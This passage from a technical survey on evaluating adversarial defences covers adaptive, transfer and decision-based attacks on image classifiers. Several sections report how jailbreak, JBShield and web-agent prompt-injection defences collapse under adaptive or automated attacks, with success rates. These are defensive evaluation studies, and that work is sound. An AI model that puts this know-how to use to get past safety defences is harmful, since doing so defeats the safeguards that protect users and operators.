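The attack loss doesn't always have to be consistent either. Another of the defences combines three networks by majority vote. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, although they knew this didn't match the voting rule, under which two networks are enough to win. They meant it as a quick first try, but accuracy fell to 1.5%, so they stopped.

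### Results across many defences

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences in that study from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas. They had the source code for all thirteen. For each defence, they read the paper, wrote down why the original attack might have been too weak, and tested their guesses. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defence's inventors had used. But no single attack would have worked on all the defences. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, count nine different attack losses among the thirteen. All but one of the development teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

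Defences for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce content its developers have forbidden. For most of the twelve, the defence's developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence, most of the success rates rose above 90%. For two defences that work by changing the prompt, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adapted ones more than 95%. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

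Knowing the defence mechanism explains only part of the attacks' success. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and some of their attacks used the model's weights. With the prompt-based defences, they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked on defended and undefended models, so persistence probably mattered more there than insight into the defence.

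The mechanism seems to have mattered more for JBShield, a jailbreak detector that computes two scores from a model's internal state and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its developers tested an attack aimed at these scores and reported 0% success. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) also built one of the detector's scores into their attack loss, but designed the rest of the loss differently. Their average success rate was 46.2% across five configurations on one open-weight model. As with the image defences, the developers knew everything about the mechanism but chose an attack loss that didn't exploit it.

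Derya and Sunar then built a replacement detector and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This suggests that a defence for language models can remain effective after disclosure. However, they invented the defence they tested, and inventors have a poor record of attacking their own defences, so an independent team might well succeed more often.

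*AutoDojo* (2026) reports another partial exception. Five defences against prompt injection had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Automated adaptive attacks succeeded against four of them but failed against the fifth, Progent.

### Attackers with and without the details

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare informed and uninformed attackers. It tested AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, some using only screenshots and others also using a list of the page's buttons and links. The attacker controlled part of a page and tried to make the agent do something harmful, such as download a malicious file. Uninformed attackers used fixed pages, while informed attackers knew each defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not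 its weights.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded. Each figure for a single defence is based on 540 runs. SnapGuard is a detector that examines screenshots. DeAction checks each action against the user's task before the agent carries it out. In-Context Defense shows the agent worked examples of caution.

| Defence | Agent with page elements: uninformed | Informed | Screenshot-only agent: uninformed | Informed |
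|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences tested | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

The averages moved by only 11 to 14 percentage points, mainly because most of the defences hardly worked against uninformed attackers either. With no defence, the fixed pages succeeded 89.3% of the time against the first kind of agent and 92.0% against the second. The large changes came from the few defences that had looked good against uninformed attackers. For the agent with page elements, someone choosing a defence from the uninformed results would have picked SnapGuard, which led by a wide margin. Against informed attackers, SnapGuard came second to DeAction, and neither helped much.

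The comparison is flawed because informed attackers also got up to ten rounds of trial and feedback on each page. Some results give a rough idea of how much those rounds contributed. On the agent with page elements, three detectors never raised an alarm on the fixed pages, so an attacker had little to gain from learning how they worked. Success against them still rose from 89.3% to between 94.3% and 95.9%, presumably because of the extra attempts. That is far less than the 65-point rise for SnapGuard, although a rate that starts at 89.3% can rise by at most 10.7 points.

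Feedback alone can also raise an attacker's success rate considerably. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) let language models attack other language models and adjust after each response. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 7.9–16.8% over fifteen rounds. It would therefore be wrong to attribute all of SnapGuard's collapse to disclosure. A cleaner experiment would give both groups the same number of attempts.

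### Does disclosure hand attackers a recipe?

A developer could read these results as an argument for secrecy, because attackers succeed 16% of the time without details of the defence and 81% of the time with them.

This is no reason to keep the details from a test team, since the 16% holds only until attackers learn how the defence works.

This argument has more force against telling the public, but how much depends on how much effort the details save an attacker. They save almost none if the defence has no weak component. Yao and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on five highly ranked models that rely on improved adversarial training. Each model's robust accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy under a standard set of attacks, and all five stayed above 57%.

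Exploiting a weak component in a defence used to require mainly expert time. In 2021, Yao and colleagues partly automated adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had insisted a year earlier nobody could do. Their tool combines known attack algorithms, attack losses, and ways of removing or imitating components that hinder attacks. It tries many combinations on a small sample of images, then tests the most promising ones on more images.

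Yao and colleagues ran their attack-search tool on 24 defended models and compared it with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four fixed attacks. On ten models, the tool lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On the rest it did about as well, usually in less time. The search took between 40 minutes and 26 hours per model on a single graphics card. For one version of k-Winners-Take-All, they removed the type of attack known to work from the tool, and it found another that left 2.31% accuracy, compared with 0.16% for the handmade attack.

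The tool needs a running copy of the defended model, but not the training data or the training algorithm. If attackers already have the model, hiding the training loss from them is unlikely to help much.

Language-model agents can now do some of the same work. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the code of published image defences and asked them to write attacks. Between them, the agents broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in real research code. An earlier version of the benchmark reported a cost of $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. It also contains some evidence against the recipe objection. Giving an agent the paper describing the defence didn't help and sometimes made it do worse, and even giving it a published attack on that defence made no significant difference. The agents usually got stuck earlier, because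 they couldn't get the code into a usable form or couldn't repair a masked gradient.

Those agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models make better use of published work. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write new algorithms for attacking language models. The agents start from 33 published algorithms and have full access to the weights. Against an open-weight model that screens for harmful requests, the best published algorithm succeeded 47.5% of the time and the best agent-written one 80%. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the figures were 82% and 100%. Most of the gain came from recombining and tuning parts of the published algorithms. Agents that started with only one of the 33 did much worse, even though they could search the internet.

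*Claudini* and *AutoAdvExBench* set different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't cleanly show change over time. Still, a developer shouldn't count on a published description being too hard for attackers to use. The expertise needed to turn a paper into a working attack is becoming easier to obtain, which makes publishing the details riskier in the short term. Secrecy is also becoming less valuable, because an automated search can find undescribed weaknesses with little effort.

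Defenders can use the same tools, and *Claudini* proposes automated attack-building as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. But finding the attacks first helps only partly if the repair causes other problems. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one web-agent detector on their own attack pages, the success rate of the fixed attacks fell from about 90% to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other.

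Both Yao and colleagues' tool and the *Claudini* agents also need a model they can run, which a description of the defence doesn't provide. An attacker who has only the mechanism and the training loss must train a surrogate and then rely on a transfer attack.

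## Hiding the target model while disclosing how it was trained

Ge and colleagues argue that researchers usually underestimate attackers with translucent-box access when testing defences. The standard test builds each adversarial example on one surrogate and tries it on the target. But an attacker who can train one surrogate can train many, and can check an image privately before using it.

### Crafting on some surrogates, filtering on others

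Ge and colleagues' procedure imitates this more patient attacker:

1. Train 16 models with the same architecture, defence and training images. They differ only through the randomness in training.
2. Pick eight at random as surrogates, and look for a small change to an image that makes all eight give the same wrong answer.
3. Set aside one of the other eight as the target. Try the altered image on the remaining seven, and keep it only if it fools at least five.
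4. Try the surviving images on the target and record how many succeed.

They repeat steps 3 and 4 with each of the eight held-out models as the target, and average the results.

In step 2 the attacker chooses a wrong class $t$ and minimises the size of the change plus the sum of the eight surrogates' attack losses:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert + c\sum_{m=1}^{8}\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z^{(m)}_i(x') - z^{(m)}_t(x'),\; -K\Big)$$

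Here $z^{(m)}_i$ is surrogate $m$'s score for class $i$, and $c$ sets the weight on fooling the surrogates relative to keeping the change small. Each surrogate's term keeps falling until class $t$ leads every other class by $K$. A larger $K$ pushes the image further past the border between classes, which makes it more likely to fool a model the attacker has never seen but usually makes the change more visible.

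The filter in step 3 helps the attacker choose among images but doesn't improve them. Suppose an attacker crafts 100 images, of which 50 each fool a fresh model 90% of the time and the other 50 each do so 30% of the time. Without a filter, about 60 of the 100 fool the target. The five-out-of-seven rule keeps about 49 of the better images and one of the worse ones, and about 44 of these 50 fool the target. The filter raises the success rate from 60% to 88% but leaves the attacker with 16 fewer successes. This is worthwhile if the target limits queries, which is the case Ge and colleagues have in mind. Readers of such a figure should check whether it is a percentage of the images crafted or of those submitted.

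### How much the extra surrogates help

Ge and colleagues compared three strategies on three sets of small images, using undefended models and several defences. Images built on a single surrogate often transferred poorly, especially when the perturbation was small. Using eight surrogates significantly raised the share of images that succeeded at the same Euclidean distance. Filtering raised it again, mostly for small perturbations. Ge and colleagues plot these gains as curves without giving percentages.

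Ge and colleagues do give the percentage of images that pass the filter, and these figures also show how much knowing the defence helps an attacker when the parameters stay hidden. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 0.8 to 1.2 in Euclidean distance. They judged that changes start to look noticeable at about 2.0. The attacker had eight surrogates in every case. Random Spiking, their own defence, replaces a random 20% of the values in an early layer with noise during training.

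| Defence on the target | Images that pass, undefended surrogates | Images that pass, surrogates with the same defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training) with adversarial training | 12.1% | 99.8% |
| MagNet | 0.6% | 96.5% |
| Random Spiking | 10.0% | 80.8% |
| Random Spiking with adversarial training | 1.7% | 79.5% |

All four defences looked strong against an attacker who ignored them, but lost most of that strength against one who trained surrogates with the same defence. This comparison is cleaner than the one on web agents because both attackers had the same number of surrogates and neither got feedback from the target. MagNet's figure is partly due to an additional change. Ge and colleagues set the surrogates' detectors to reject ten times as many ordinary images as the target's would, which gave the attack a margin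 for error.

Transfer depends heavily on the size of the perturbation, so a transfer rate reported without a distance means very little. When both the attacker and the defender used Random Spiking and adversarial training, 4.0% of images passed at distances up to 0.4, 33.0% between 0.4 and 0.8, and 99.2% between 1.6 and 2.0.

A surrogate trained exactly like the target isn't always the best choice. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models at distances up to 0.4, adversarial images from undefended surrogates transferred 35.0% of the time, compared with 47.8% for images from surrogates trained with defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities. A test team that knows how the developers trained the target should therefore also try surrogates trained in other ways.

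These attackers knew the target's training images and trained their surrogates on them. Ge and colleagues mention a weaker attacker who knows only the general distribution of the data. Such an attacker would probably do worse.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*. They say that the success of a transfer attack depends on how similar the surrogates are to the target, at least near the borders between classes that matter for the attack, and on how well the attack finds changes that would fool models in general, not just the surrogates.

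For the toy classifier, both can be worked out exactly. Let the target's score have weights $w$ and the surrogate's have weights $v$, with an angle $\theta$ between them. An attacker who moves a distance $d$ in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest also lowers the target's score, by $d\,\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta$. To bring a target score of $s$ down to zero, the attacker therefore needs:

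$$d = \frac{s}{\lVert w\rVert \cos\theta}$$

The target has weights $(3, 4)$ and gives the input $(2, 2)$ a score of 4, so an attacker who knows the weights must move the input a distance of 0.80 to fool it. Suppose training two surrogates gives $5a + 2b - 10$ and $2a + 5b - 10$. An attacker who follows the first must move the input 0.94 to fool the target, and one who follows the second must move it 0.83. Adding the two scores largely cancels their errors, which point in different directions, and gives a direction of $(1, 1)$, which requires a move of only 0.81. With a budget of 0.82, an attacker who uses either surrogate alone can fool that surrogate but not the target, while one who combines them can fool the target.

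In a deep network, the best attack direction changes from one point to another, and an attack can easily exploit a quirk of one surrogate that no other model shares. Suya and colleagues compare this with overfitting. Many methods for improving transfer try to prevent it, for example by smoothing the gradient, randomly altering the image at each step, or attacking a network's intermediate layers, which may be more similar across models than the outputs are.

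It is less clear why independently trained networks share so many weaknesses. Ge and colleagues suggest that models fit the narrow range of natural images too closely and perform badly just outside it. If so, models trained on similar images should fail on similar inputs, but Ge and colleagues don't test this directly.

### What weakens transfer

Ge and colleagues reason that if a defence does better when its parameters are hidden, the improvement must come from randomness in training, since the attacker knows everything else. They designed Random Spiking to add more of that randomness. At distances between 0.4 and 0.8 on CIFAR-10, 93.0% of images passed the filter when surrogates and target were all undefended, compared with 50.8% with Random Spiking and 33.0% with adversarial training added. The error rate on ordinary images rose from 4.4% to 5.7% with Random Spiking and 6.3% with both.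 It is hard to say how much of the benefit came from models differing more from each other and how much from each model being harder to fool.

A difference in architecture can also weaken transfer. Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected published results for a transfer attack called LGV on three ImageNet models. LGV caused errors on 89.6% and 82.2% of images for two of the models but 45.4% for the third, although all three misclassified similar shares of unaltered images (23% to 29%). Testing only the third model would have made the attack seem much weaker.

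Sometimes the attacker stops too early. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks and found that images fooled the surrogates almost immediately, while most still failed on the target. Success against the target kept rising long after that, from under 20% to nearly 80% for one attack. But against a model with adversarial training, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept improving until the end.

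A test team can't use the surrogates under attack to decide when to stop, because the attack is designed to do well on those models. Held-out surrogates, like the seven in Ge and colleagues' filter, would probably be a better guide. Suya and colleagues left open the problem of deciding when to stop.

They also found that easy tests hide differences between attacks. When each pixel could change by up to 16/255, nearly every attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against ordinary models. When that limit was halved to 8/255, some attacks succeeded less than 60% of the time. Against an adversarially trained model, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. A defence may therefore survive one transfer attack only because that attack is weak.

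### What data, architecture and queries add

Fenaux and Kerschbaum sorted recent attacks by what the attacker knew and compared the published success rates. On ImageNet, attackers who knew an undefended model's parameters caused errors on more than 95% of images. Three transfer attacks that used the target's training data and training procedure, but not its parameters, reached 72.4%, 79.7% and 93.5%, while a fourth reached only 19.1%. These rates include images the model would have misclassified anyway, about a quarter of all images on ImageNet. Even so, Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks "might not be as difficult as previously thought".

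Most of the comparisons involve different attacks, models and budgets, so small differences mean nothing. The most useful one tests a single attack, AEG, against the same network architecture on CIFAR-10. When the attacker had the target's training data but only a list of possible architectures, the attack caused errors on 97.3% of images. When the attacker knew the exact architecture but had only similar data, the figure was 87.0%. This suggests that having the training data helped the attacker more than knowing the exact architecture, although the AEG paper doesn't report the second target's error rate on unaltered images.

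Having the wrong kind of data seems to weaken an attack much more. The BIA attack caused errors on 93.5% of ImageNet images when the attacker had ImageNet data, and on 47.2% of CIFAR-10 images when the attacker had neither the training data nor data from the same distribution. The gap somewhat exaggerates the effect because the ImageNet models made more mistakes before the attack, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider the second figure unreliable because it comes from a custom model. They still regard training data as critical to transfer attacks. They also found that most of these attacks used the target's training procedure to build surrogates, though the papers didn't list it as something the attacker knew.

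There is much less evidence on defended models. None of the transfer attacks compared on ImageNet had been tried on one. On CIFAR-10, five defended models had an average error rate of 42.5% under AEG (the paper prints 47.5%, but its figures for the five models average 42.5%). Two white-box attacks averaged about 42%, but they faced different and mostly newer defences, so the similar averages don't show that hiding the parameters is useless. On the one AEG target with standard adversarial training, the attack raised the error rate from 12.9% on unaltered images to 21.6%.

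Adding queries to an attack that uses surrogates can make a large difference, as Suya and colleagues showed when they overturned a published claim about ODS-RGF. This attack queries the target, reads the scores, and uses surrogates to decide which changes to try next. Its developers reported that it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, a random search that uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could, by building each image on the surrogates, trying it on the target, and running the Square Attack only on images that failed.

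| Attack | Uses the four surrogates? | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

In the original comparison, one attacker knew more than the other, but the difference in their results was credited to the method. When both had the same knowledge, the older attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as the new one. An average of 117 queries is about what we would expect if 95% of the images transferred on the first attempt and the rest needed as many queries as before.

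A defender could make the same mistake when setting a query limit. If they measured the Square Attack without surrogates, they would think attackers needed about 20 times as many queries as they do. Evaluators who disclose the training procedure and also allow queries should therefore test attacks that use both. Ge and colleagues left query-based attacks for future work, so their figures don't cover this case.

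As of 2023, Suya and colleagues had found no published attack designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's. They think this may be the most relevant case in practice, because people can download large collections of images but can rarely sample from a company's private data.

### Is a hidden target a fair test?

Ge and colleagues give two reasons for hiding the model while disclosing how it was trained. First, the setup is realistic, especially in research, because published papers generally describe the architecture, the training process, the defence and the exact dataset. Second, it can measure partial progress. They regard robustness to white-box attacks as the ultimate goal but aren't sure it is achievable, and a test that every defence fails can't show which is better. Some real attackers also can't query their target. Suya and colleagues give the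 example of a malware writer who can't send trial files to the victim's detector.

The main objection is that such a test measures the attacker's ignorance of the parameters, which may leak. Ge and colleagues liken their threat model to Kerckhoffs' principle, with the parameters as the key. But a key has to be easy to replace, and their experiment shows that parameters meet that condition poorly. A developer who retrains after a leak gets another model from the same training procedure, and the 16 models in the experiment are related in this way. Without a defence, every image in the 0.8 to 1.2 range passed the filter, so retraining would have achieved almost nothing. Even with Random Spiking and adversarial training, 79.5% passed.

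Parameters may also fail the other condition, which is that an attacker can't extract the secret. Ge and colleagues accept that detailed answers to queries might let an attacker estimate the parameters very precisely, which would turn translucent-box access into white-box access.

The objection rules out using a hidden-target result as the main measure of robustness, but it is weaker against using one alongside a white-box result, as Ge and colleagues recommend. If a model keeps 15% robust accuracy against attackers who have the parameters and 60% against attackers who don't, 45 percentage points of the second figure depend on the parameters staying secret. A company may be willing to rely on that secrecy for a model on its own servers, but it should know it is doing so.

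The second test can also expose mistakes in the first. Anyone with the parameters could run the transfer attack too, so the best white-box attack can never be worse than the best transfer attack. If the transfer attack does better in practice, the white-box attack was faulty. For example, projected gradient descent fails on the toy classifier that rounds its inputs, but attacking a surrogate without the rounding produces an input that fools the classifier.

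A successful attack on a hidden target is strong evidence against the defence. If the image stays within the stated budget, it also refutes a claim of robustness against white-box attackers, because they could have found the same image. A failed attack supports a claim only about attackers who have similar data, no more surrogates, no better transfer method, and no ability to query the target. From Ge and colleagues' results, a developer could say that 33.0% of targeted images passed the filter at distances of 0.4 to 0.8 when the attacker had eight surrogates trained on the same data with the same defence. Those results would not support a claim that the model resists every attacker who lacks its parameters, because some of those attackers could search for adversarial examples using only the target's decisions.

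## Testing whether decisions alone are enough for an attack

An attacker can often find adversarial examples for an image classifier using only the labels it returns. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes, and each label shows which side of it an input lies on. By querying enough inputs on both sides, the attacker can locate points on the boundary as precisely as they like. Hiding the weights, gradients and scores makes this slower but doesn't move the boundary further from the original image.

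An attacker who sees only labels learns very little from most of them. A small change to a correctly labelled photograph nearly always leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker doesn't learn which changes would help. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives this as the reason such attackers have to search the narrow region around the decision boundary.

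Brendel and colleagues designed an attack that uses only the model's decisions. It starts from an image that already gets a wrong answer, however little it looks like the original, and then reduces the difference while keeping the answer wrong. Most earlier attacks start from the original image and change it until the model errs.

### Finding the boundary by bisection

The toy classifier outputs "positive" when $3a + 4b - 10$ is above zero. The original input, $(0, 0)$, scores $-10$, so it is "negative". The attacker wants to find a "positive" input as close to $(0, 0)$ as possible, and already knows that $(4, 0)$ is "positive".

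The answer must change somewhere between the two inputs. The attacker queries the midpoint, $(2, 0)$, and gets "negative", so the change lies between 2 and 4. The next answers are "negative" at $(3, 0)$, "positive" at $(3.5, 0)$ and "negative" at $(3.25, 0)$. Each query halves the interval. After ten queries, the interval is $4/2^{10}$ wide, or about 0.004, and contains the true crossing point at $a = 10/3$, about 3.33.

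The attacker now has a "positive" input 3.33 away from the original. But the nearest point on the boundary, $(1.2, 1.6)$, is only 2 away. Bisection finds where one line crosses the boundary, so the attacker also needs a way to choose a better line.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack does this with a random walk. For an untargeted attack, the attacker starts from an image of random noise that the model doesn't give the original's label. For a targeted attack, they start from any image that the model assigns to the target class. They then repeat three steps:

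1. Make a small random change that leaves the distance to the original the same, and query the result.
2. If the answer is still the one the attacker wants, move slightly towards the original and query again.
3. Keep the new image if it still gets that answer. Otherwise go back to the previous one.

The attacker adjusts both step sizes during the attack. If the boundary is roughly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of the sideways moves should leave the model's answer wrong. If far fewer do, the sideways step is too long. The attacker also shortens the step towards the original when it fails too often, and the attack is finished when this step is close to zero.

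On ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet photographs, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were about as small as those from gradient-based attacks, which need the network's weights. The median squared change per pixel value was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $0.75 \times 10^{-7}$ for DeepFool and $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the Carlini and Wagner attack. However, the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

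The attack needed those 1.2 million queries to converge, but an attacker who only wants a convincing image can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries produced a picture that people clearly recognise as a cat but the model still labelled a Dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, one that recognises over 500 brands and another that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. They used only the top name that the service returned and ignored its confidence scores. The perturbation was as small as on the ImageNet networks for some images, but for most it was much larger and sometimes left slightly noticeable noise. They show ten examples and give no success rate, so the test proves that decisions can be enough to attack a deployed system, but not how often they are.

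### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack wastes many queries, because whenever a random move fails, the attacker discards it and learns almost nothing. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Each round of their attack has three steps:

1. Bisect the line between the current image and the original, and stop just on the wrong-answer side of the boundary.
2. Query random points close to this image, and use their labels to estimate which direction leads most directly away from the boundary.
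3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the answer is wrong.

The attacker then bisects again from the new image. For the second step, let $x_t$ be the image on the boundary, $u_1, \dots, u_B$ random directions of length 1, and $\delta$ a small distance. Let $\phi$ be $1$ when the model gives the answer the attacker wants and $-1$ when it doesn't. The estimate is:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

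A point on the wrong-answer side adds its direction to the sum, and a point on the other side adds the opposite of its direction. Every term therefore points at least partly into the wrong-answer region. The parts that run along the boundary point all ways equally often and tend to cancel. The sum therefore points roughly at right angles to the boundary, which is the direction an attacker with the weights would have got from the gradient. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate approaches this direction as $\delta$ shrinks to zero.

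Bisection leaves the image slightly off the boundary, so in practice more of the random points fall on one side than on the other. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average of the $\phi$ values from each one before taking the sum.

On the toy classifier, four directions are enough to show the method. From $(3.33, 0)$, the attacker queries points slightly to the right, above, to the left and below. The first two come back "positive" and the last two "negative":

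$$\hat{g} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(1,0) + (0,1) - (-1,0) - (0,-1)\big] = (0.5,\, 0.5)$$

The true direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the estimate is off by about 8 degrees. The first step is as long as the current distance, 3.33, and moves the attacker to $(5.69, 2.36)$. Bisecting the line from there to $(0, 0)$ gives a boundary point at $(2.15, 0.89)$. This round reduces the distance from 3.33 to 2.32, and a second round with a shorter step reduces it to 2.15. Each round takes about 15 queries.

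With real images, the estimate is far rougher. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximation for the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. For a point exactly on the boundary and answers without errors, it comes to:

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\pi (d-1)}{2B}}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. With the 100 random points that HopSkipJump uses in its first round, the cosine is 0.14, and raising it to 0.5 would take about 1,600 points. The attack still works because even a poor estimate usually helps a little, and the attacker gets a new one in every round.

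### How close attackers get for a given number of queries

Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on the same images. The table gives the median Euclidean distance between the original and the adversarial image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Images and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
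| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, one chosen label | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, one chosen label | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

With full access to the model, the Carlini and Wagner attack needs an average perturbation of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 to produce a chosen label. HopSkipJump takes 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match that. On ImageNet, the Carlini and Wagner average is 0.96, and HopSkipJump was still far from it after 25,000 queries. How much an attacker's ignorance of the model protects it therefore depends heavily on the size of the image and on whether the attacker needs a chosen label or just any error.

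The table also shows how easily a test can mislead. Someone who tested an ImageNet model with the Boundary Attack and stopped at 5,000 queries would report a median distance of 31.95, but HopSkipJump reaches 2.30 with the same access and number of queries.

According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), work since the Boundary Attack has cut the number of queries by one to three orders of magnitude. Several newer attacks search over directions instead of images. The attacker picks a direction from the original image, uses bisection to measure the distance to the boundary, and then looks for a direction in which that distance is shorter. For the toy classifier, the distance is 3.33 along the first axis, 2.5 along the second and 2 in the best direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses this distance to measure success, and its attacker sees only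 the top label. Research on targeted attacks also continues, and *GuidedRay* (2026) is a recent example.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

Masked gradients stop projected gradient descent, but an attacker who uses only the model's decisions doesn't need its gradients. Decision-based attacks are therefore a useful check on whether a defence has moved the decision boundary or only hidden it from gradient-based attacks.

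Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but when Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks, they found perturbations not much larger than on ordinary ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the median squared size of the perturbation rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042. On CIFAR-10 it more than doubled, which makes the perturbation itself about 1.5 times as large.

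Chen and colleagues attacked three defended MNIST models with HopSkipJump, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.3. The attack succeeded against a distilled model 86% of the time with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. It also succeeded 82% of the time with 2,000 queries against a defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the image. It succeeded only 11.0% of the time against a model with adversarial training, even with 50,000 queries.

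So a defence that really changes the model can withstand the attack, which means the attack isn't unrealistically strong. That 11.0% was still higher than the 7.4% a standard gradient attack achieved with full access to the same model, so the gradient attack had understated the model's weakness. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers try HopSkipJump first when they evaluate a new defence. It takes little effort to set up, because the test attacker doesn't have to work out what has happened to the gradient.

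### Preprocessing

Most image systems crop, resize or compress an image before passing it to the classifier. Knowing these steps can help a decision-based attacker a great deal.

The toy classifier from earlier rounds each input number to the nearest tenth. Bisecting from $(4, 0)$ towards $(0, 0)$, the attacker finds that the answer changes at 3.35, then queries four points 0.01 away. Moving left or right changes the rounded first number, but moving up or down makes no difference, because the second number still rounds to zero. The estimated direction is $(1, 0)$, so the attacker steps to the right, bisects back to the same place and is stuck. An attacker who knows about the rounding can instead query points 0.2 away, which gives the estimate $(0.5, 0.5)$ as before and lets the attack continue.

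Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured the same effect on an ImageNet classifier. The table gives the average Euclidean distance that HopSkipJump reached when any wrong label counted as a success. That distance was 3.6 against the classifier alone.

| Preprocessing step | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
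|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by keeping the nearest pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Reduce each pixel value to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Arithmetic explains the result for shrinking. The system keeps only about one pixel in 21. An attacker who doesn't know about the shrinking spreads the change over every pixel, which makes the perturbation longer by a factor of $1024/224$, or about 4.6, and $3.6 \times 4.6$ is almost exactly 16.5. With that knowledge, the attacker shrinks the image first, runs the ordinary attack on the small version, and then looks for the full-size image that is closest to the original while still shrinking to the attacked version.

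Neither more queries nor a better algorithm made up for the missing information. In targeted attacks, the distance levelled off after about 10,000 queries and stayed larger for the unaware attackers. With the shrinking step in place, the weakest of three attacks got the distance down to 5.8 when the attacker knew about the step, while the strongest got it down only to 16.5 when the attacker didn't.

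Attackers can work out a defence's preprocessing even if it is kept secret. Sitawarin and colleagues first search for two images that differ by the smallest possible amount in a single pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Both images lie so close to the boundary that almost any further change is likely to give them the same label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step and alters both images in ways that this step would erase. If the guess is right, the labels can't change, but if it is wrong, at least one probably will, and the attacker tries another guess.

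In tests on randomly chosen public models, it took an average of 52 queries to identify a crop, 70 to identify the JPEG quality and 49 to identify a commonly used resizing step. Identifying the resizing step took an average of 632 queries if the attacker had to consider every size from 200 to 800 pixels. The attacker needs to make these queries only once per system and can then attack as many images as they like.

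Real attackers therefore need only a few hundred extra queries to recover hidden preprocessing. A test team that isn't told about the preprocessing may not think of recovering it, and may then report that adversarial examples have to be 4.6 times as large as they really do.

### Randomness

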